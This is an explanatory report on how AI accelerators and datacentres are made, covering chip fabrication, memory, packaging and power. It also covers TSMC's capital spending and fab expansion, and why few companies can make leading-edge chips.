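# Chip Factories, Datacentres and the Supply of AI Compute to 2030

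## What has to be made and built before a frontier AI model can run?

Frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day, run on thousands of specialised chips working together in large buildings called datacentres. The processing capacity these chips provide is usually called compute. Developers need compute to train a model and then to respond to its users around the clock. The chips are AI accelerators, processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations at the same time. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), which began as chips for drawing images on a screen. Google has its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium.

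One company designs an accelerator, another manufactures the chip, others supply the memory, and others build the servers and the datacentre. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these stages. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI chips and datacentres, and much of what outsiders know about quantities and timings comes from its estimates.

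### Design and fabrication

The work starts at a chip designer such as Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon, or Huawei in China, whose chips go through a separate manufacturing chain. Engineers decide what the chip should do, write an abstract model of its logic, and use software to turn that model into a physical layout of the circuit. They simulate and check the layout many times before manufacturing begins. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* puts the design time for a cutting-edge AI chip at a year or longer. Google's second-generation TPU went into service 27 months after the first, and the third and fourth generations followed at 15-month intervals. Broadcom is Google's long-standing partner on the TPU, and Epoch AI lists Marvell and Alchip among the firms that support Amazon's in-house chip team.

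These designers send their finished files to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. For nearly all AI accelerators, the foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes them in factories called fabs. A designer has to choose a process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, early on, because the foundry supplies separate design rules for each node and a layout drawn for one needs changes before it can be used on another. Nodes have names like N3 and N2, or "3-nanometre" and "2-nanometre", but these names no longer measure any length on the chip. The newest nodes in volume production are called the leading edge, which in 2026 means the 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre classes. TSMC is spending heavily on more leading-edge capacity, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* describes a plan to start N2 production at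 five facilities within a year.

Fabrication begins with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light onto it through a patterned plate. They wash away part of the coating, etch the exposed material, and remove the remaining coating. Then they add another layer and start again. The whole process takes hundreds of steps, first to form the transistors and then to build the metal wiring that connects them. The finest layers at the leading edge need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Because the steps must happen in sequence, a leading-edge wafer spends about three months in the fab, by a common rule of thumb.

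A finished wafer carries many copies of the same circuit, each of which is called a die once it is cut out. Accelerator dies are large, so a wafer gives only dozens of usable ones. The exact number depends on the yield, the share of dies without defects. Epoch AI's middle estimate for the price of a 3-nanometre wafer is $20,000, which works out at hundreds of dollars per die. The finished accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

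### Memory and packaging

The die does the arithmetic, but it needs a constant supply of data, and ordinary memory is too slow and too far away. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and connected vertically through the silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it in their own fabs, while TSMC is making the logic dies. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI. The next stage, packaging, can't begin until the HBM arrives. Epoch AI assumes that the memory goes into the package about eight weeks before the finished accelerator is sold, with an upper estimate of 16 weeks.

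That next stage is packaging, which for most chips used to mean putting a protective cover and some connectors on a die. For AI chips it has become much more demanding. TSMC's main version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the dense wiring between them. In Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, one processor die sits among six memory stacks. If the packaging fails, the manufacturer can lose both the die and the memory.

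Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and final tests take about eight more. Epoch AI uses a working figure of ten weeks for the time between finishing a wafer and selling the accelerator. This delay ties up a lot of money. In January 2026 Nvidia's balance sheet showed $8.8 billion of unfinished products, valued at cost, and another $8.8 billion of finished products not yet sold. An unfinished chip may have a complete logic die but still lack its memory and packaging, both of which have been in short supply.

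### Servers, buildings and power

Contract manufacturers, such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta, mount the packaged chips on circuit boards. They add ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and assemble the result into servers that slot into tall racks. One of Nvidia's current designs, the NVL72, links 72 GPUs in a single rack. Technicians at the datacentre then connect the racks to power, cooling and each other. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* uses a working assumption of three months between a chip's sale and its first day of work, though the real delay could well be longer. Including the time in the fab and the ten weeks to a sale, a blank wafer takes about eight months to become working compute, provided that a building is ready for it.

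The building is often the slower part. Its owner is typically a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large datacentres; the five biggest are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent Alphabet. Hyperscalers record the cost as capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, machines and servers. Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* describes a 100-megawatt datacentre as tens of thousands of computers in rows, in buildings the size of several football fields, with industrial fans pushing chilled air through and thick bundles of fibre-optic cable overhead. The largest new sites are at least ten times that size.

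Large AI datacentres take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's satellite images and permit records. The quickest on the list was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which xAI began and SpaceX now owns. Quartz (2026) reported a target of 12 months for it to reach gigawatt scale. These figures probably understate build times, because some include dates that were still in the future and Epoch AI records the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached each milestone.

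The last requirement is electricity. A utility has to bring a gigawatt (GW), or one billion watts, to one site unless the owner generates it there. That is roughly the output of a large nuclear power plant. The need for power partly explains where datacentres are built. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* mentions Texas, where natural gas is plentiful and permits are easier to get. Good figures for how long it takes to add power are hard to find. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, an article reposted on neonvagabond.xyz, puts a typical solar, wind or battery project at about five years, including permits and grid studies, and a new transmission line at about a decade. These are loose numbers from a weak source, but if they are roughly right, a company can build a datacentre well before the grid can supply it.

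A site's power capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW), is the most electricity it can draw at any moment. Its energy use is the power it actually draws, added up over time. For a large datacentre, a convenient unit of energy is the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a thousand gigawatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a 1 GW site running at full capacity all year would use 8.76 TWh. A 1 GW site averaging 70% of its capacity would use about 6.1 TWh.

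A datacentre's size in gigawatts can refer to the power drawn by the chips alone, by the servers, or by the whole facility. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* estimates that a datacentre draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators, because cooling, networking and other server components also use power. A modern accelerator draws about 1,000 watts, so a facility that draws 1 GW in total can power around half a million of them. The cost per gigawatt also depends on which power is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

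### Counting compute

Accelerators differ so much in speed that analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's rated peak number of 8-bit arithmetic operations per second by the same figure for an H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 rates at about 2.3 times an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Josh You, 2026) reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the compute in them doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

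The H100-equivalent is still a number based on specification sheets. How much work chips do in practice also depends on their memory and on how fast they can pass data to each other, and these do not improve at the same rate as arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore work well for adding up different kinds of chips, but less well for measuring how much useful service those chips deliver.

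Figures for compute also measure either the stock, which is everything in existence at a given date, or the flow, which is what factories add over a quarter or a year. Headlines often confuse the two. Epoch AI estimated that designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. The other 4 million were the last quarter's flow, which had been sold but was not yet running, assuming a one-quarter lag between sale and use.

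If factories then delivered another 20 million in a year and no old chips were retired, the stock would double to 40 million. If they delivered 20 million again the year after, the stock would grow by only half, to 60 million, even though no factory had slowed down. Growth rates for "AI compute" can therefore differ without conflicting, because some measure the stock and others the flow, often over different periods. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the quarterly flow has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

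### Why older chips are a poor substitute

A developer can train a large model on old accelerators, but this takes more chips, and more servers, buildings, power and cooling to support them. In Epoch AI's chip sales data, 147,645 of Nvidia's A100s, the generation before the H100, equal 46,554 H100-equivalents, or a little over three A100s for each H100. An A100 draws 400 watts and an H100 draws 700, so matching one H100's rated performance with A100s takes about 1,270 watts, 1.8 times as much power. At Epoch AI's prices of $12,000 per A100 and $25,000 per H100, it also costs about $38,000 instead of $25,000, and it fills about three times as many server slots.

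A site limited by its grid connection would get only about 55% as much rated compute from A100s as from H100s. The H100 is itself now an old chip. By late 2025, Nvidia's GB300 gave 2.33 times as much computing per dollar as the H100, according to Epoch AI's figures.

The manufacturing node accounts for only part of these gains. Epoch AI also credits better chip architectures and the move to less precise arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per second. The best-selling accelerators do not always use the newest node. TSMC made Nvidia's Blackwell chips of 2025 on its 5-nanometre family of nodes, although 3-nanometre production was already well under way. TSMC's comparisons between its own nodes come closer to isolating the fab's contribution. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* claims up to 55% less power for its 7-nanometre node than for its 16-nanometre one, with three times as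 many logic circuits in the same area. For A14, which it plans to bring into volume production in 2028, TSMC promises 25–30% less power than N2 at the same speed and about 20% more density. These are a manufacturer's figures for its own products, and the first comparison spans a bigger jump than the second. Still, cutting the power bill by a quarter would save the owner of a gigawatt site a great deal of money.

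Older accelerators stay in use for years, mostly on less demanding work. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading Nvidia chip, from the V100 onward, and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

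## How much is TSMC investing in new fabs, and where?

TSMC makes nearly all the world's AI accelerators, so its spending on fabs today limits how many accelerators anyone can buy a few years later. Its capital expenditure was $40.9 billion in 2025, and it expects $60–64 billion in 2026. Most of the fabs it is building are in Taiwan. Its largest foreign site is in Arizona, where it plans to invest $265 billion but has given no completion date.

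### Capital expenditure since 2019

| Year | TSMC's capex, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 2019 | about 15 |
| 2020 | about 17 |
| 2021 | about 30 |
| 2022 | about 36 |
| 2023 | about 30 |
| 2024 | 29.8 |
| 2025 | 40.9 |
| 2026 | 60–64 (company guidance) |

Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, gave the 2024 and 2025 figures in January on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The rounded figures for 2021 to 2023 are consistent with the totals he gave of $101 billion for the last three years and $167 billion for the last five. Spending nearly doubled in 2021, when the pandemic had made chips scarce, and peaked in 2022. Then demand for phones and PCs weakened, and TSMC spent less for two years.

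The 2026 figure is guidance, TSMC's own public forecast, which it can change at any time. In January TSMC expected to spend $52–56 billion. In April it pointed to the top of that range, and in July it raised the range to $60–64 billion on its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It kept that range in October even though it raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

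C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, attributed the July increase to customers' continued requests for more capacity and to higher machine prices. Newer nodes also need more investment for the same output. Huang said in January that capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more at N2 than at N3, and that A14 will cost more still. The middle of the 2026 range is about 50% above 2025 spending, but because of these higher costs, the new capacity it pays for has probably grown by less than that.

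TSMC plans to spend 70–80% of its 2026 budget on advanced processes, about 10% on specialty technologies, such as those for image sensors, and 10–20% on packaging, testing, masks (the patterned plates used in lithography) and other items. At the midpoint of its guidance, that is $43–50 billion for advanced processes, about $6 billion for specialty technologies and $6–12 billion for the rest. Wei said the last range is wide because TSMC moves money to whichever stage is holding up production. In July that included testing machines.

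### Spending compared with revenue

TSMC is spending far more on capex than a year ago, but its revenue has grown almost as fast. Capex was about 34% of revenue in 2025, when revenue was $122 billion. In 2026, capex of $60–64 billion would be 34–36% of revenue of about $176 billion. Revenue was $40.2 billion in the second quarter, 12% more than in the first, which implies about $35.9 billion for the first. It was $46.7 billion in the third quarter, and TSMC expects $52.3–54.3 billion in the fourth. The annual total uses the middle of that range.

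TSMC can pay for this investment out of its own income. In the third quarter, its operations brought in about NT$920 billion in cash and it spent NT$443 billion on capex, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, which includes a Chinese transcript of the October earnings call. It ended the quarter with $126 billion in cash and securities.

TSMC's capex was $15.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $13.8 billion in the third, so it must total $30.5–34.5 billion across the first and fourth quarters to reach the full-year guidance of $60–64 billion. If TSMC spent about as much in the first quarter as the $11.5 billion it spent in the last quarter of 2025, it would need to spend roughly $19–23 billion in the fourth, at least a fifth more than in the second. That is possible, since payments bunch up when machines arrive, but a full-year total near the bottom of the guidance range looks more likely than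 one near the top.

Most of the growth comes from AI. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators and processors for servers and PCs, rose from 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 29% to 21%. AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of 2025 revenue, or a little over $20 billion. In January TSMC forecast that revenue from AI accelerators would grow by more than 50% a year from 2024 to 2029, or roughly ninefold overall. In July Wei said growth would be stronger than that but declined to give a new number.

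The 3-nanometre node accounted for 33% of wafer revenue in the third quarter, the 5-nanometre family for 28%, the 7-nanometre family for 10% and the new 2-nanometre node for 8%.

### Board approvals and forecasts for 2027

News reports also give figures much larger than $60–64 billion, because TSMC's board approves money well before the company spends it. The board approved $29.44 billion in August (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC approves US$29.44 billion capital budget for expansion*, 2026) and another $40.9 billion on 10 November. The year's four approvals total about $146.6 billion (EconoTimes, *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion*, 2026), more than twice the year's capex guidance. TSMC will spend the money over several years as construction proceeds and machines arrive.

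The November approval included $19.4 billion for advanced-process equipment, $10.8 billion for property and leased assets, and $4.6 billion for advanced packaging and for mature and specialty processes. The remaining $6.1 billion was for research and recurring needs in 2027. *台積電 2027 年資本支出可能上看 850 億美元，美銀維持買進、目標價 3,100 元* (謝, 2026) summarises an August Bank of America report, which found that buildings and cleanrooms made up 35% of approvals over the previous 12 months, down from an average of 47% in 2024 and 2025. TSMC seems to be moving from constructing buildings to installing the machines that make chips.

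TSMC has not given a capex figure for 2027. It did offer a three-year outlook during the pandemic boom, and an analyst asked for another in July, but Huang would say only that the next three years will be far above the last three. That leaves outside estimates:

| Forecaster | Reported in 2026 | TSMC's capex in 2027, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average of analysts surveyed by Bloomberg | October | 75 |
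| Citi | October | 81 |
| Deutsche Bank | October | 84 |
| Goldman Sachs | October | 85 |
| UBS | October | 90 |
| Bank of America | November | 83 |

张 reported the Bloomberg, Goldman Sachs and UBS figures. The Citi and Deutsche Bank figures come from two articles on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *花旗预计台积电到2027年营收增幅或保持四成以上，明年AI相关营收增长或接近翻倍* (2026) and *德银点评台积电(TSM.US)财报* (2026). The newest figure is Bank of America's, from 12 November. According to 钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速*, the bank thinks $80–90 billion is possible and puts the market consensus at about $80 billion. In August it put the consensus at $75 billion and its own forecast at $78 billion, so expectations have been rising.

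Citi also expects $90 billion in 2028. Together with the midpoint of this year's guidance, Citi's forecasts bring the total for 2026 to 2028 to $233 billion, more than twice the $101 billion TSMC spent in the previous three years. But the forecasters all see much the same company statements and board approvals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent estimates would be.

### Where TSMC is building

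Wei said on a call in October that TSMC would build 13 leading-edge and advanced packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six more abroad. News reports of the call disagree on how many fabs are under construction. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reported nearly 20, while 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* reported nearly 25. The transcript 张 published gives nearly 20, but the summary above it gives nearly 25. Wei's breakdown adds up to 18 or 19, so the lower figure is more likely to be right.

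The following fabs have a known node or type, mostly from the January and October calls.

| Fab | Node or type | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | N2 | since late 2025; output still rising |
| Tainan, Taiwan, first new fab | N3 | first half of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new fab | N3 | first half of 2028 |
| Arizona, first fab | N4, in the 5-nanometre family | since late 2024 |
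| Arizona, second fab | N3 | third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab | N2 and newer | under construction, no firm date |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | specialty | since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | N3 | 2028 |
| Dresden, Germany | specialty, for cars and industry | under construction, no firm date |

TSMC expects its yearly capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027. It has decided to build four more N3 fabs in three countries, which is more unusual because N3 has been in production for years and TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target. The decision suggests that TSMC expects demand for N3 chips to last well beyond the move to N2. It is also converting some 5-nanometre machines to make N3 wafers, which adds output sooner than building a new fab would.

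TSMC's largest investment plan is in Arizona, where Wei added $100 billion in July to the $165 billion already announced. The extra money is for several fabs at 2 nanometres and below, and for advanced packaging. Wei guessed that this would mean four or more buildings. In January, TSMC was applying for permits for a fourth fab and its first packaging plant in the state, and had just bought a second large piece of land nearby.

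In July, Wei told analysts that TSMC had a plan for spending the $265 billion but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market and on customers. The sum is more than four years of TSMC's worldwide capex at the 2026 rate, so most of the spending is probably well in the future. Taiwan's government has to approve its companies' investments abroad, and by September it had approved $44 billion of TSMC's US investment since December 2020, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). That is about a sixth of the plan.

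TSMC's plans for Texas are at a much earlier stage. In October, Wei said TSMC had sent a team to assess sites there. TSMC was also talking to Terafab, a chip factory project that Tesla and SpaceX started, about using some of its capacity (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab*, 2026). Wei said several arrangements were possible as long as TSMC ran the fab. TSMC has not committed any money to either idea.

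### Why it builds abroad, and what that costs

TSMC says it is building abroad because customers want some of their chips made in more than one place and because governments help to pay. Its biggest customers are American. A second source has some value to a company like Nvidia or Apple even in normal times, regardless of how much the Arizona fabs would help if Taiwan's fabs stopped.

The US government has offered TSMC money and protection from tariffs. In 2024 it awarded the company up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for Arizona under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to bring chipmaking back to the country. A tax credit may be worth much more. It covers 35% of the cost of qualifying chip plants and equipment that come into use from 2026 onward, up from 25%. Construction has to start by the end of 2026, which gives TSMC a good reason to start building early.

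Tariffs give TSMC another reason to build in the US. Under the trade deal that the US and Taiwan announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the US, and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. In return, the US would limit its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%. While building a US fab, a chipmaker could import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the separate chip tariffs. Once the fab was running, the limit would fall to 1.5 times its capacity. A fab in Arizona would therefore also let TSMC export more chips from Taiwan to the US free of those tariffs. US tariff policy has been unsettled since the announcement, so these terms may not be the ones in force in December.

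Building abroad lowers TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the chips. Huang said in October that new overseas fabs would take nearly 2 percentage points off the margin in 2026, and 3 to 4 points in the next few years as more US fabs start up. On this year's revenue, 2 points is about $3.5 billion, and 3 to 4 points would be $5–7 billion a year. TSMC can afford this because its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, up from 59.9% for 2025 as a whole, and its long-term target is only 56% or more. Starting up N2 production is lowering the margin more than the overseas fabs are. In July, Huang put that effect at 3 to 4 points for the second half of 2026.

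Arizona may already be doing better than these figures suggest. According to 謝, Bank of America estimated that the site's net margin, which counts all costs, was about 38% in the second quarter without subsidies, up from minus 90% in 2025 but below TSMC's overall margin of about 50%. The site's sales had risen 145% in a year but were still only about 4% of TSMC's total. This is one bank's estimate for a single quarter, and costs will rise again as more fabs open.

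### How TSMC decides how much to build

TSMC has to commit to a fab long before it knows what it will sell. Customers start working with it at least two to three years before they need chips from a new node, which gives it a good view of their product plans. It then makes two estimates of demand, one from customers' orders and plans and one from the size of the whole market. It also talks to its customers' customers, mainly the big cloud companies, some of which now ask TSMC directly for capacity.

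The forecasts TSMC receives are too high when added together, because every chief executive expects to win market share and they can't all be right. Wei told analysts in July that he believed each of them, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC therefore decides for itself how much to discount the forecasts, and Wei admitted that its judgement might turn out wrong.

TSMC also checks whether its customers will have somewhere to install its chips. In July Wei said the company was looking at AI datacentres' buildings, locations and racks to make sure that its chips would not end up in storage. By October it was sending its own teams to check construction and power supplies at US sites, and Wei said the cloud companies were well prepared. These checks can identify a datacentre that is running late, but they are much less useful for predicting whether people will pay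 for what it produces in 2029. TSMC also has a strong interest in a favourable result.

TSMC spreads the cost of its machines over several years as depreciation, which it has to book whether or not the machines are busy, so a half-empty fab costs almost as much to own as a full one. Bank of America expects TSMC's depreciation to grow by about 20% a year from 2026 to 2028. If sales keep up, margins will hold, but if AI demand stalls just as the new fabs open, the depreciation will reduce profits. Chipmakers have been through this many times, which is why TSMC talks so much about spending discipline even when its customers are short of chips.

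For now, TSMC is more worried about building too little than too much. In July, Wei called the gap between demand and supply very big, but declined to quantify it when an analyst suggested 30–50%. In October, as 郑 reported, he couldn't say whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC was adding capacity. TSMC's forecast of the equipment it needs nearly doubled within six months, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026), which summarises a September talk by Jeffrey Hou, a senior vice president. Capex guidance for 2026 rose by only about 15% between January and July, so much of that equipment is presumably for later years.

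Competition also makes it riskier for TSMC to invest cautiously, because customers that can't get its wafers have a reason to help Samsung or Intel improve. Wei said in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others, and Deutsche Bank took this as a sign of large capex increases in 2027 and 2028. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he said in July that he couldn't rule out a dip before then.

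TSMC also plans to make small investments in companies that create that demand. When asked in July whether TSMC would invest in its customers' customers, Wei said it didn't make such arrangements. But in November the board approved investments of up to $500 million each in the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI* (Chen, 2026). The two stakes together would cost less than 2% of this year's capex, but a slump that left the new fabs short of work would also reduce the value of the stakes.

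## Why do so few companies make leading-edge chips?

TSMC gets most of the world's leading-edge orders partly because few other companies can make the chips. Around 2000, more than twenty companies could make chips on the newest node, among them IBM, Motorola, Texas Instruments, AMD, Fujitsu and Toshiba. Most made their own designs in their own fabs. Each new node cost more than the last, and each time a few companies decided not to pay for it. Texas Instruments stopped developing its own leading-edge processes in 2007, AMD spun off its fabs in 2009, and in 2015 IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip plants. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018. That left TSMC, Samsung and Intel, with China's SMIC some way behind.

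### Market shares

| Second quarter of 2026 | Foundry revenue, $ billion | Growth since first quarter | Share of foundry market |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 40.2 | 12.1% | 72.5% |
| Samsung | 3.26 | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| SMIC | just over 3 | 20% | 5.4% |

These estimates are from the research firm TrendForce, as reported in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026). TSMC's share was a record. The ten largest foundries added about $5.5 billion of revenue in the quarter, and TSMC accounted for nearly 80% of that increase.

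Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) calls this the "pure-play" market, a term normally used for companies that make chips only for others. But the ranking includes Samsung, which also makes its own chips. It covers every node, including old ones used for car parts and power supplies, but excludes the processors that Intel makes for itself.

TSMC's share of advanced foundry work is higher than its share of the overall foundry market. Nodes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 77% of its wafer revenue that quarter. TSMC would have had around 80% of the advanced market even if all of Samsung's and SMIC's revenue had come from such nodes, which it certainly did not. Its share of AI accelerators is higher still, since Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on it for their main products. According to 郑, Wei said in October that almost all AI companies work with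 TSMC, though he was referring to the number of customers, not chips.

### Time and fixed costs

In July, Wei told analysts that it now takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build the capacity and bring it up to high volume (TSMC's second-quarter call). A company that decided today to enter the business would therefore reach high volume between late 2031 and late 2033. If TSMC keeps the gap between nodes at roughly three years, as it is between N2 and A14, the newcomer would have to compete with a node newer than A14.

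A company that makes leading-edge chips also has to pay for research before it sells any, and that research costs about the same whether the company later makes ten thousand wafers or a million. TSMC's operating expenses, most of which go on research and development, were about $3.1 billion in the second quarter, or 7.8% of its revenue. Samsung's foundry business took in $3.26 billion in the same quarter, so it would have had to spend nearly all its revenue to match them.

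### Yield

A fab can have the right machines and still make mostly defective chips. Yield, the share of dies that work, falls as dies get larger or fatal defects become more common. In the simplest model, it equals e^(−AD), where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre.

If D is 0.1, a phone chip of 1 square centimetre yields about 90%, while an accelerator die of 8 square centimetres yields 45%. If D doubles to 0.2, the phone chip still yields 82% but the accelerator falls to 20%. A foundry with slightly more defects than its rival can therefore get acceptable yields on phone chips but far too few working AI chips. Designers reduce the problem by including spare circuits, so that they can switch off a damaged part and sell the rest, and real yields on large dies are better than this formula suggests.

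Engineers reduce defects by running wafers, testing the dies and tracing failures back to a particular machine or step. The more wafers they run, the faster they find the causes, so the foundry with the most orders usually improves fastest, and better yields bring it more orders. TSMC can also learn from making large numbers of small phone chips. Its N2 process first earned revenue in the second quarter, as suppliers stocked up for new iPhones, and rose from 3% to 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the next quarter.

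Foundries rarely publish yields for real products. Two years before volume production of its A14 process, TSMC reported a yield close to 90% on a 256-megabit memory circuit. That is encouraging for TSMC, but the circuit is far smaller than an accelerator die.

### What an emptier fab costs

A leading-edge fab costs roughly $20–30 billion. Take one that costs $25 billion and can process 50,000 wafers a month, with room for 60 large accelerator dies on each wafer. These are round numbers for illustration. If the owner spreads the cost evenly over five years, depreciation is $5 billion a year. (Buildings last longer than that, but machines are most of the cost.)

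The capital cost of a good die is the yearly depreciation divided by the number of good dies made in the year:

| | 70% yield | 40% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 90% full | $220 | $386 |
| Fab 50% full | $397 | $694 |

The leader's fab is 90% full and has a 70% yield, so it makes 540,000 wafers a year with 42 good dies on each. The challenger makes 300,000 wafers with 24 good dies on each. Because the two companies bought identical fabs, each of the challenger's good dies carries more than three times as much capital cost as the leader's.

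If the leader charges $20,000 per wafer, Epoch AI's middle estimate for the 3-nanometre node, its customers pay $476 per good die. To match that, the challenger can charge only about $11,400 for a wafer with 24 good dies, but its depreciation alone is nearly $16,700 per wafer. The challenger therefore loses about $1.6 billion a year before paying for silicon, chemicals, electricity or staff.

A challenger with either poor yield or a half-empty fab, but not both, would cover its depreciation and have $2,000–3,500 per wafer left for running costs, which probably isn't enough. If wafers sold for $30,000, even a challenger with both handicaps would just about cover its depreciation. Whether anyone else can survive therefore depends largely on the leader's prices, and TSMC has been fairly restrained. Wei said in July that the company would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, as memory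 makers had been able to, because its customers could not survive that. Such an increase would also make it easier for rivals to make money.

TSMC has a further advantage in its older fabs. A machine is fully depreciated after five years but can go on making wafers. TSMC introduced its 7-nanometre node in 2018 and its 5-nanometre family in 2020, and together they still brought in 38% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the machines used for these nodes are fully depreciated, while a newcomer would have to bear depreciation on all of its machines.

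### Why customers rarely switch

Switching foundries means redoing part of the chip's design, just as switching nodes does. Few companies use two foundries for the same chip, but Tesla does for its AI5, which is meant for self-driving systems. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that Samsung had to complete its own version of the chip for its 2-nanometre process. Tesla has to test both versions and make its software run the same on each.

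Wei told analysts that a customer choosing a foundry needs about five years to learn the technology, make test chips and then work with the foundry to prepare capacity. A customer that leaves also risks losing its place in the queue. One unnamed executive told Reuters that his company already used TSMC and had to be careful about Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, because it could not return to TSMC if the project failed (凤凰网's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026) carries the story in Chinese). This is one person's fear, and TSMC has made no such threat in public, but when wafers are scarce, customers have reason to worry about losing supply even without one.

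Customers also have to show the foundry their unreleased designs. TSMC doesn't sell its own chips, so it has little use for those designs. Samsung competes with some customers in phones, and Intel with others in server processors. Wei lists technology, manufacturing and customer trust as the three things that win business. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and trust probably matters less than yield. Apple bought its iPhone processors from Samsung for years while the two companies were suing each other.

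### Samsung

Samsung's foundry shows that reaching a node first isn't enough. It started 3-nanometre production in June 2022, about half a year before TSMC, but its yields were poor and the largest customers stayed with TSMC. According to *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years* (Farooqui, 2026), the business has lost billions of dollars a year since then because it lacked the orders to pay for its fabs. In June, forecasters expected a profit in the third quarter, but in late October it was still only hoped for.

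Samsung's order book looks better than it has for years. The company has a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI chips at a new fab in Taylor, Texas. *엔비디아·브로드컴 손잡고 美테일러 증설···삼성 파운드리 반격* (고, 2026) reported that work was starting on a second Taylor fab, and that Samsung had a strategic agreement with Broadcom and closer cooperation with Nvidia. Samsung has also raised prices on its 5-nanometre and newer nodes, which a foundry short of work usually can't do. In December, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) reported that Amazon and Google were considering Samsung because they couldn't get enough 2-nanometre capacity from TSMC, although this interest may not lead to orders.

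Reports differ on when the Taylor fab starts production. The headline of Farooqui's *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (2026) said it was in production by September. Two months later, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) reported that trial operations would start in December and mass production in 2027. The September report may have referred to a few early wafers, so 2027 is the safer date. Liang argues in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (2026) that the fab's yields will determine both Tesla's delivery schedule and whether Broadcom places 2-nanometre orders.

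High memory prices have made Samsung's main chip business extremely profitable, and it can use that money to cover years of foundry losses. Samsung's contract to make chips for Tesla is large for the company but worth only about five weeks of TSMC's current revenue.

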